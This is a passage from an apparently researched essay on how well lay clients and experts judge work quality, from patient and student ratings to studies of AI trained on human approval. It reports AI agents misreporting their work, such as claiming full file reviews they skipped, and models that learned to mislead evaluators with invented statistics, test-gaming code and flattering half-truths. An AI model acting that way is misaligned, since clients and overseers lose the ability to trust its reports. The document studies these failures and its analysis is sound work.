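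Length does not explain everything, though. Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in length between their three kinds of medical answer. In the legal study, people preferred the AI's advice even though it was shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170.

The legal advice also suggests that lay people do not always prefer easier reading, since GPT-4o's text was harder than the lawyers' by a standard measure of sentence and word length. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they did not test this. In the medical and fiction studies, by contrast, readers favoured text they found clear. Perhaps people expect legal advice to sound difficult. A developer cannot rely on one style to win over every client, but could measure acceptance to find out what works in each field.

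How confident the advice sounds may also affect how lay people judge it. A lawyer in the study told a tenant that a certain argument was "a hard argument to make", which is useful but not very reassuring. Schneiders and colleagues point out that lawyers hedge because they have reputations and licences to protect, whereas language models often sound surer than they should. They offer this as a possible explanation, but did not vary how confident the advice sounded.

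A confident tone can hide the fact that an agent skipped part of its work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review and found that in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file entirely unread. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent misled the reader by claiming a full review or not mentioning the gap. Agents were also more likely to miss planted defects in these runs. A client who reads "all documents reviewed" has to check the agent's records to find out whether it is true.

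Agents may also continue when the data cannot support a conclusion. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested this with analytical projects in which the right decision was sometimes to stop. Experts who did not know which agent had written each report found that agents acted on invalid evidence in an estimated 47% of the cases where they should have stopped (uncertainty range 31% to 61%). To a lay client, a report with a recommendation probably looks more finished than one that explains why it makes none.

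The fiction study has the best evidence on how surface features affect experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, trained readers liked a passage less the more likely Pangram rated it to be AI-written, while general readers were much less sensitive to this. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect on trained readers before fine-tuning and close to none of it afterward.

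Clichés are a real fault in fiction, so the trained readers were right to object to them. But experts who spot bad work partly by its mannerisms lose that clue once the mannerisms are gone. In a market report, stock phrases and a muddled forecast might often appear together. If an agent learned to avoid the phrases but still got the forecast wrong, an analyst who relied on the phrases as a warning would be less likely to catch the error. The professionals in GDPval also rewarded good formatting, and the physicians who knew they were reading AI answers marked them down, so experts can be too generous as well as too harsh.

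### Help for someone who cannot check the work alone

Warning people that AI code can be risky does not enable them to check it. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who make software by describing it to an AI, from professional developers to people who cannot code. Awareness of the risk was widespread in all groups, but the ability to evaluate and debug the code depended on experience. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that even among programmers, juniors accept output that passes superficial checks, while seniors insist on small changes, tests and checking by hand.

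An AI critique can help a great deal, at least when the judge is a specialist. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited researchers with PhD-level expertise to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each expert proposed questions in a field where they had published, and picked the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. The team hid 143 claims with known answers among the others, including 120 with planted errors such as a reversed cause and effect.

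Without help, the specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 claims correctly. They got 56 wrong, and only 23 of the claims were sound, so they must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors, or 27%, and may have missed as many as 47%. The specialists were working in their own fields, and their pay depended partly on passing the hidden checks.

An AI system then checked the same claims. Where it disagreed with a specialist, it presented its evidence, and the specialist compared this with the existing explanation and decided which was stronger. The percentages that Huang and colleagues report for the first round work out as follows:

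| First AI system's verdict | Claims | Specialists right before | Specialists right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 104 | 64 (62%) | 96 (92%) |
| Wrong | 39 | 23 (59%) | 19 (49%) |
| All | 143 | 87 (61%) | 115 (80%) |

The specialists and the AI together did better than either alone; the AI alone scored about 73%. The AI's mistakes misled the specialists on four claims they had originally judged correctly. After two more rounds with stronger AI systems, accuracy reached 90.9%. The first round of disputes took about a third as much expert time as the original check.

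However, the test favors a suspicious critic, because 120 of the 143 claims were false and someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The experiment also gave the specialists several kinds of help at once: a second look, more time, an AI's criticism and the evidence for both sides. No comparison group looked again without the AI. Time spent on the disputes clearly mattered. In a simulation where the specialists examined only a quarter of the disputes, accuracy after the first round was 66.4% instead of 80.4%.

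A lay client would probably gain less, because choosing the stronger of two explanations still takes some knowledge. But choosing should be easier than finding the problem unprompted. If an AI critic told the parts maker's directors that two of the forecasts counted plug-in hybrids and three did not, they could look up the definitions themselves.

Asking more lay people is a cheaper way to get a second opinion. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites earlier research in which small crowds matched professional fact-checkers at judging the accuracy of news. This works when most individuals are right more often than wrong, but otherwise voting makes errors more likely. Shekar and colleagues' participants accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers. If three such people voted independently, the majority would accept about 95%.

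Clients can also leave the checking to an automated judge, but it may be lenient. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests how well agents analyse microscope images, an AI judge and an expert applied the same checklist. The judge passed 27% of the items that the expert failed, and failed 7% of those that the expert passed. It sometimes did not look at files that the expert opened. Such a judge could still be a large improvement for a client who would otherwise accept nearly everything, since it caught about three-quarters of the faults that the expert found.

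When an AI judges the work, someone has to notice its mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to review them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a faulty assessment and 17% after seeing a correct one.

Checklists have a similar weakness when inexperienced people apply them. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers developed criteria in conversation with people who knew the objects, then had a colleague who had not taken part in those conversations apply them. Lacking that context, the colleague read one criterion as forbidding any embellishment, which was stricter than its designers had intended.

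## Satisfied patients, students and customers: the record from human services

Patients, students and motorists live with the results of the services they rate, unlike the people who rated medical answers and legal advice for researchers. Researchers have compared these clients' satisfaction with deaths, later exam results, laboratory tests and second inspections. Satisfied clients had sometimes been better served, but in other cases their satisfaction was almost no guide to the quality of the service. Factories that hired their own pollution auditors had good reason to be pleased with false reports.

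### Patients

Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older people, offers hospitals money for higher patient satisfaction scores on a standard survey, according to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*. Paying for satisfaction makes sense if satisfied patients also tend to be well treated.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known evidence against this. It used a national survey that followed 51,946 adults for two years each, and checked which of those surveyed from 2000 to 2005 had died by the end of 2006. The most satisfied quarter of patients were less likely than the least satisfied to visit an emergency department, but more likely to be admitted to hospital. Their care cost 8.8% more, and their risk of dying was 26% higher.

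A doctor who orders every scan a patient asks for might make the patient happier, but also increase the bill and occasionally cause harm through an unnecessary procedure. But sick people may also see their doctors more often, grow attached to them and die sooner for reasons unrelated to their care. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic disease, self-rated health and earlier spending, though no survey records everything about how ill someone is.

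Brenda Sirovich, a doctor, was suspicious of the size of the effect. *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes her published response, in which she points out that the 26% excess in deaths far exceeds the more immediate effects, such as a 12% excess in hospital admissions. If extra treatment were killing people, the difference in treatment should arguably be at least as large as the difference in deaths. This comparison is not decisive, because the confidence interval for the excess in deaths was wide, from 5% to 53%.

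*Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* used another national survey, of 10,157 adults, and found that those in better physical and mental health were more satisfied. On that evidence, the satisfied group should have had fewer deaths, not more. But people with higher medical spending were also more satisfied, and high spending is often a sign of serious illness. So satisfaction may have led to worse care, or it may just have been more common among people who were already in danger. The Hospitalist quotes Fenton and colleagues' conclusion that "we do not fully understand what drives patient satisfaction".

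Most other research is more favourable to patients' judgement. Patient Safety Learning's *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* summarises Doyle and colleagues' 2013 review of 55 studies. Patients who reported better experiences tended to have better health, both by objective measures and by their own account. They were also more likely to take their medicine as advised and to use screening and immunisation services. The review found only "some evidence" of a link between patient experience and the technical quality of care or adverse events, which are harder for patients to assess. Picker's *New systematic review explores link between patient experience and patient safety* covers 30 studies of safety and describes the links as positive but inconsistent.

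Some of these links may exist because satisfaction changes what patients do. Someone who trusts a doctor may be more willing to take their pills or mention a worrying symptom. Good relations with patients would then help the treatment work, as well as being a sign of its quality. Satisfaction can improve the result in few other services; drivers' opinions of a bridge, for example, don't affect whether it stands.

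Studies of hospitals also differ from Fenton and colleagues on spending. Tsai and colleagues, whose work the perioperative primer describes, found that Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient in the 30 days around major surgery at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores. Much of the difference came from fewer readmissions and cheaper care after discharge. The two results could both be true, because Tsai compared hospitals while Fenton compared individual patients. A hospital's average evens out differences in patients' temperament, so it may be a better guide to the care. Spending is a poor measure of quality in any case. The same primer cites a review of 61 studies in which higher spending was associated with better care in 34%, with worse care in 30% and with neither in the rest.

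It also matters what patients are satisfied with. *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites research by Boulding and colleagues that found patients happier with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. Patients know whether anyone explained which pills to take at home, and confusion about pills can put them back in hospital. They are much less able to judge whether they needed a scan. Monash Health's library report *Patient experience & quality of care* (2023) includes a study that linked satisfaction to surgical complications as well as readmission. Patients with an infected wound know that something has gone wrong, so part of that link may come from patients reporting what happened to them.

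### Students

Many universities use student ratings to decide which teachers to promote. To find out whether the ratings reflect learning, researchers need to know how much students learned from each teacher, which is hard to measure. Good students may choose particular teachers, and teachers often set and mark their own exams. Students who had a bad introductory teacher can also drop the subject, so researchers can't see how they would have done in the next course.

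*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoids all three problems by using the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The registrar spreads women and male athletes evenly across classes and otherwise assigns students at random, so no teacher gets the best ones. Every class in a course has the same syllabus and exam. Each calculus teacher marks the same exam question for all the students, so a generous marker cannot favour one class. Students must also take the follow-on courses, including Calculus II and six engineering courses, whatever their major.

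Carrell and West checked whether the random assignment had worked by testing whether Calculus II teachers appeared to affect the grades their students had already earned in Calculus I. Since a real effect is impossible, an apparent one would have meant that some teachers had been getting better students. Carrell and West found no such effect. Rothstein, whose work they cite, ran a similar check on school data without random assignment and found that fifth-grade teachers appeared to have large effects on their pupils' fourth-grade scores.

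The Academy's students gave higher ratings to calculus teachers whose classes did well in the exam. Carrell and West ranked the teachers and found a correlation of 0.36 between ratings and exam results, but −0.31 between ratings and the same students' results in later courses. The teacher whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

Asking students directly how much they had learned did not help. Teachers who scored a point higher on "Amount you learned in the course" were 0.59 standard deviations better than their colleagues at raising calculus results, but 0.47 standard deviations worse at raising later results. Students seem to have known roughly how well their teacher had prepared them for the exam, but not how well they would be able to use calculus afterwards.

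Teachers saw the exam in advance, so they could choose how closely to teach to it. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced teachers may have stuck to the exam material while experienced ones covered more ground. This would fit the results, since classes with experienced teachers did worse in calculus and better in later courses. But students with disappointing calculus grades may also have worked harder in those courses. In that case the popular teachers might not have taught any less, although their ratings would still be a bad guide to later results.

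The differences between teachers were small. A teacher one standard deviation above average raised calculus scores by less than half a point out of 100 and had a similar effect on later courses. The evidence that higher ratings went with worse later results is weaker than the rankings suggest. Only three of the six rating questions had a negative relationship with later results that was significant at the 5% level. In an earlier version of the paper that covered all subjects, Carrell and West made the milder claim that ratings were "poor predictors" of later achievement. The safest conclusion is that the ratings did not identify the teachers whose students did best later.

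Universities had long relied on more encouraging evidence about student ratings. In a typical study, several classes take the same course and exam, and researchers compare each class's average rating of its teacher with its average mark. Cohen combined 68 such studies in 1981 and found a correlation of 0.43, meaning that classes that rated their teachers higher also tended to get higher marks. Guides for new teachers were still repeating this decades later.

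Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that small studies had produced this result. A correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant in a study of five classes, but only 0.20 in a study of 100. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to be those with unusually high correlations. One study of five classes did report a correlation of 0.89, while the largest study, with 190 classes, reported 0.04. Cohen had given every study the same weight regardless of size.

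Uttl and colleagues collected 97 studies and found an average correlation of 0.23 between teachers' ratings and students' learning, which fell to 0.12 when they corrected for small-study effects. Only 34 of the studies accounted for students' prior knowledge or ability, and in those the corrected correlation was −0.06 (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.07). The researchers conclude that students do not learn more from highly rated teachers.

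That may be a little too strong. Results varied across the 34 studies by more than chance would explain, so an average near zero could combine courses where ratings are informative with others where they mislead. The Academy's ratings did have a modest positive relationship with results in the same course. Abrami and d'Apollonia, whom Uttl and colleagues quote, also defend ratings as a way to identify teachers who set standards neither too high nor too low for their students. Uttl and colleagues reply that the standard students consider suitable may not be enough for the next course or a career.

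Ratings also depend on things teachers cannot control. In one psychology department, fewer than 10 of 340 students were very interested in taking any of the statistics courses, while nearly half were very interested in abnormal psychology. Students tend to give better ratings to courses they already wanted to take, so statistics teachers start at a disadvantage.

### Buyers

Products such as blenders are much easier to test than teachers. *Navigating by the stars*, a study by de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, compared Amazon user ratings with test scores from the magazine *Consumer Reports* for 1,272 products in 120 categories. According to CU Boulder (2016), de Langhe's university, the one of two products with the higher user rating also did better in the tests 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

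Buyers may care about things the magazine does not test, such as whether a blender is pleasant to use. The three researchers also looked at second-hand prices, since reliable products should keep more of their value. User ratings did not predict those either. The ratings tended to be higher for more expensive products, perhaps because people assume a high price means high quality. Many of the average ratings also came from too few users to be informative.

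Köcher and Köcher, in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, found the same weak relationship between ratings and test scores. But in *Imperfect Progress*, a published reply to de Langhe and colleagues, Simonson argues that user reviews often greatly improve people's ability to judge products, and that buyers can combine them with other information. Both sides could be right, since a buyer learns little about a blender from an average of 4.3 stars, but a written review that mentions a handle breaking after three months could be very useful. The 57% figure also includes pairs of products with almost identical ratings, where nobody should expect the stars to help much.

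### Motorists

Car repair is a credence good, meaning that customers often can't judge its quality even after buying it, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of honest work. In one field experiment, undercover researchers took a test vehicle to garages, sometimes posing as one-time customers and sometimes as customers who might come back. Unnecessary repairs and missed faults were widespread, and the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the service.

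A garage loses a possible regular over bad service only if the customer notices it, so the hope of repeat business may not lead the garage to treat that customer better. A motorist who has paid for an unnecessary part still drives away in a working car. If the mechanic missed a fault, the motorist may take it for a new problem when it finally causes trouble.

Reputation can still give customers some protection. Rasch and Waibel used undercover tests by the German Automobile Association and found that garages with little concern for their reputation had a stronger incentive to overcharge. Competition and high competence reduced that incentive. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023), another field experiment, found that online ratings helped identify repairers who did appropriate work at reasonable prices. The ratings were particularly useful on platforms that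 filtered out untrustworthy reviews. Perhaps pooled reviews reveal problems a single customer would miss, because a few reviewers will have asked for a second opinion or compared their bills with other people's.

Emissions tests involve a different problem, because the driver may prefer a lenient inspection to an accurate one, since other people have to breathe the exhaust. California drivers choose which garage inspects their car's exhaust, and *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. Garages that failed more cars also lost business from other drivers.

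### Auditors

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has a similar problem on a larger scale. Factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. An auditor visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution, but the factory chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator to test the effect of changing this arrangement. It included 473 plants, most of them textile factories.

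Independent technicians checked the ordinary audits by making unannounced visits and taking the same readings in the same places. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot in the air), but the technicians found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not suspiciously low. Only 19% of the technicians' readings were in that range.

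Across all the pollutants, the technicians found about 44% of readings over the limit, while the auditors reported about 16%, so the audits left out nearly two-thirds of the violations. The auditors often seem to have skipped some of the measurements, since plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit and a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory.

The plants had no cause for complaint because they got the result they wanted at a low price, and an auditor known for leniency could expect more work. The regulator needed accurate reports but was not the client, and it knew the reports were too unreliable to use for enforcement.

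The experiment changed the audits of a randomly chosen half of the plants in four ways. Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, so plants could no longer choose their own. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Technicians rechecked a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, and the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

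Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

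The four changes were introduced together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforced one another. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could have secretly paid its assigned auditor a little extra, and rechecks alone would have done little to discourage leniency while plants still hired their own auditors. Some false reporting also continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' readings for particulate matter were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the technicians'.

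Better-informed clients would not have solved this problem. Unlike a patient, who may not know that a scan was unnecessary, a plant manager could easily know that an audit was false and be glad of it. As with these plant audits, organisations often choose and pay the company auditors and credit-rating agencies that examine them.

### When satisfaction was informative

Satisfaction was most informative when people reported on something they had experienced and could recognise as good or bad, such as the instructions they got on leaving hospital. It also helped to combine many people's reports and remove the untrustworthy ones, as the better repair platforms did. A large number of ratings was not enough by itself. Whole classes of students rated their calculus teachers, but the averages still did not show which teachers had prepared them well for engineering.

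Timing explains part of that failure. Students usually rate a course in its last few weeks, before they have had to use what they learned. Asking them again a year later might produce better answers, but only if they could trace their difficulties in engineering back to the calculus teacher. A motorist who never learns that a repair was unnecessary will be just as satisfied a year later.

In Gujarat, collecting more ratings from the plants, or collecting them later, would not have helped, because the plants benefited from the false reports. A useful rating would have had to come from someone harmed by those reports, such as the regulator or people living near the plants.

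## Training on approval: the experiments on misled evaluators

Pollution auditors in Gujarat had a reason to please the factories that hired them. Training an AI model on people's approval creates a similar incentive.

A model trained on thousands of verdicts from evaluators who sometimes accept faulty reports can learn which mistakes they tend to miss. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Before training, approval may be a fair guide to quality, because much of what makes an answer convincing also makes it right. Training then favours whatever convinces evaluators and does not penalise errors they fail to notice.

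Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate this directly with human evaluators, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Earlier researchers had mostly found models exploiting a flawed automatic score in ways that a person would notice, or had deliberately steered models towards deception. Wen and colleagues did not steer their models this way. They call the result unintended sophistry, meaning that a model gets better at convincing people that wrong answers are right, although its developers only wanted better answers.

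### Correctness, approval and the training reward

The experiment involves three quantities. Correctness is whether an answer is right. Human approval is whether a person with limited time thinks it is right. The training reward is an automatic score that imitates human approval, because paying people to judge every attempt during training would cost too much. For the parts maker's report, these would be whether the forecasts are sound, whether the directors believe them, and a program's estimate of whether the directors would believe them.

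People approve some wrong answers, and the automatic score does not always match what people approve. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested scoring models on features such as length, jargon and vagueness, and found that the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations. A model that exploited only errors in the score would do limited harm, since people would see the bad work and reject it. Wen and colleagues therefore tested whether people would also approve the trained models' wrong answers.

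In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens, and had to pick one of two possible answers and argue for it. Panels of three to five readers with no time limit had settled which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues trained the model separately on two rewards. The task-specific reward was modeled on people's verdicts on similar arguments. The general reward was modeled on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two models.

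In the programming task, the model wrote a solution in Python. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average, but it earned the training reward by passing just the two simplest. Wen and colleagues chose this reward after a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another and higher than the 0.49 for correctness.

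The evaluators for the reading task were 35 people hired on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had dropped applicants who did badly in a trial round. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned from $1 for a wrong verdict given with full confidence to $9 for a correct one given with full confidence.

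The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions in each task, from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

### More approval for wrong answers

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

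Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

The acceptance formula, A = s·c + f·(1 − c), shows where the extra approval came from. Here c is the share of correct answers, and evaluators accept correct answers at rate s and wrong ones at rate f. Their error rate is E = (1 − s)·c + f·(1 − c). Adding the two gives

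A + E = c + 2f·(1 − c).

If c stays the same, the rise in wrongly accepted answers is half the combined rise in A and E. For programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14.4 points. Out of every 100 programs, the students accepted about 14 more after training, and nearly all of the extra ones were wrong. With the task-specific reading reward, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about five fewer right ones.

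A developer who saw only the approval rate would have got a very different impression. About 35% of the programs were correct before training, and the published rates imply that the students accepted about 65% of those, compared with 30% of the wrong ones. If the students had stayed as good at telling them apart, a 14.3-point rise in approval would have meant about 40 more correct programs in every 100. (The estimate is rough, because Wen and colleagues measured acceptance of wrong answers only on questions that both versions got wrong.)

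Laziness does not explain the results, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes when judging the trained model, so the effect was not caused by a few gullible people.

### Invented statistics and tangled code

One reading question was about what would happen if money were redirected towards open-access journals, which are free to read. The untrained model argued loosely for the wrong answer. The trained model backed the same wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator accepted it because of them. In other cases, the trained model picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were also more consistent. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer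 and finished by defending the other, which made the error apparent.

In the programming task, one of the trained model's programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator thought of, while the untrained model's program failed the first test its evaluator tried. The trained model's wrong programs also tended to be harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which the trained model's programs were good at passing.

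Developers who check a few examples themselves may not notice the problem, since they can miss the same errors. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. A similar detector had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing on these models.

### Rewarding correctness directly

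As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness. The reading model was rewarded only for a right answer, and the programming model only for a program that passed every test. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions, chosen at random. Correctness rose, and the evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the original rewards. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than further training itself, had made the errors harder to spot.

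In the control, approval rose only slightly, or even fell, although the work had improved. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the answer, so the explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators said they were unsure. A developer who used approval to choose between the two kinds of training would have picked the one that produced more convincing mistakes.

Rewarding correctness instead of approval requires an answer key, which exists for exam questions but not for questions about the future of the electric-vehicle market.

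### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training was much less ordinary than it looked. They examined the code and found that the automatic scorer in the reading task received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the passage. The model usually received only the beginning of the passage. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question.

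A model in that position has little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it can still learn to sound right. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original training, each model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version with the general reward. They gave the model and the scorer the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Training now raised correctness from 49% to 72%, whereas the original set-up had left it at about 50%. They do not dispute the general danger, which has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how often normal training has such effects.

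Wen and colleagues said that the restrictions were deliberate, because people with limited time do not check long texts either. But the paper never mentions the missing passages, and it describes the training as standard. The criticism is serious for the two reading results.

The repaired experiment is good evidence that training on imitated approval can improve work when the model and its judge both have the information they need. It does not show that people would no longer be misled, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. Even after the repairs, 28% of the answers were wrong, and nobody measured how convincing the wrong answers had become.

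Chandna and colleagues also ran a version that kept their other changes but restored the original restrictions, so the scorer again saw no passage and the model saw only a shortened one. Correctness stayed close to chance. They say that reward hacking had already disappeared, meaning that correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. But that definition would not cover the original study's main finding, which was that approval rose while correctness barely moved.

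A scorer that cannot see the passage is quite a good model of the parts maker's directors, who have to judge the report mostly from its own contents, though it is a poor model of careful AI training. The other restriction is less realistic for commissioned work, since a good agent can look up what it needs.

The programming result has fewer known flaws. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model could write at most 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, so the size of this effect is unknown. The reward was also weak because it required passing only two easy tests. A developer could have used more of the tests, but a client who tries two simple examples before accepting a program does not have more tests to use.

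The time limits probably made the evaluators look worse too. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a whole passage, but the evaluators had three. With more time, they could have checked more of the invented quotations. However, people who grade finished work often inspect it quickly. The Remote Labor Index's graders, for example, spent about 11 minutes on projects that had taken professionals many hours.

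Both original models were also very small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A more capable model will make fewer errors, but it can also make the remaining ones more convincing.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested newer models, from the Qwen3 family, that earned rewards only for changing a listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, the larger model's measured effect on beliefs rose from 0.37 to 0.86. In one set of test games, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also invented more claims in unrelated scenarios about house showings and nutrition.

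The models told the stubborn listener more falsehoods than they told a neutral one. A client who is hard to convince but cannot check the facts may therefore get more made-up claims instead of better evidence. However, the reward was harsher than ordinary approval because it gave no credit for being right, and the models had only four and eight billion parameters. It is uncertain how strongly approval training would affect a leading agent that writes a forty-page report.

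### Judging with hindsight

Another remedy is to ask people for their verdict later. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer who needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, chooses among three products. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about the rest.

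Under ordinary feedback, the customer rates the service immediately after choosing, but under hindsight feedback, the customer first learns whether the purchase has the required feature. During training, a larger language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. In a check on ten scenarios with two shops each, this model preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people every time.

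Liang and colleagues scored the result for the customer separately from the rating. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price at which the customer could have met the requirement, divided by the price paid. In one training run, immediate feedback produced almost perfect ratings, 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average result of −0.71, which is worse for the simulated customers than buying nothing. Hindsight feedback lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the result to 0.18.

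In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 set with no specified resolution and assured the customer it was 8K. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended an 8K set for $1,438.

Liang and colleagues then tested two such chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each one.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
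|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Result for the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row, which corresponds to acceptance at delivery, shows almost no difference between the chatbots, and a difference appeared only after people learned what they had bought.

According to Liang and colleagues, hindsight works because the customer no longer has to predict the outcome. A customer who rates the advice immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. The simulated outcome does not depend on the chatbot's sales talk, so raising false hopes no longer improves the rating. The simulation can be imperfect. When the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the outcomes, the average result fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

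A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), looked more closely at what immediate feedback had taught the same models. It measured how often a chatbot told customers that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted.

| What the chatbot's information showed | Said yes before training | Said yes after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
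| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common in the test, so the chatbot had good grounds for about 73% of its assurances before training and only about 39% afterwards. Separate measurements of the chatbot's internal beliefs suggest that it had mostly stopped reporting what its information showed, rather than become much more confused about the products.

Misleading half-truths also did customers nearly twice as much harm after training, and became more harmful than unsupported claims. A half-truth might mention an investment fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risks. A client who checked such a report sentence by sentence might find nothing false. These results come from the same small models and simulated shop as the first study, so they help explain its findings more than they independently confirm them.

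### Hindsight from real clients

In the simulated shop, somebody already knows whether the television is 8K, an advantage most clients lack. The parts maker's directors could not learn from a simulation how many electric vehicles people will buy in ten years unless it used a better forecast than the report's. For work like this, a developer would have to wait for real consequences.

Waiting for the results of advice before grading it could take a long time. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much an early grade can miss. If each year's results count γ times as much as the previous year's, then after n years the largest difference that could still appear between the results of two pieces of advice is γⁿ of the largest possible total difference. With γ = 0.9, that is 59% after five years and 12% after twenty. These figures are the worst case, and a badly planned factory might fail in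 its first year, but few developers could wait even a year for a grade.

Clients also see only the consequences of what they chose. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and would have found that the racks adjusted, with no sign of having overpaid by $180. The parts maker could likewise fail to notice that a report had left out a better site if the factory it led to was profitable.

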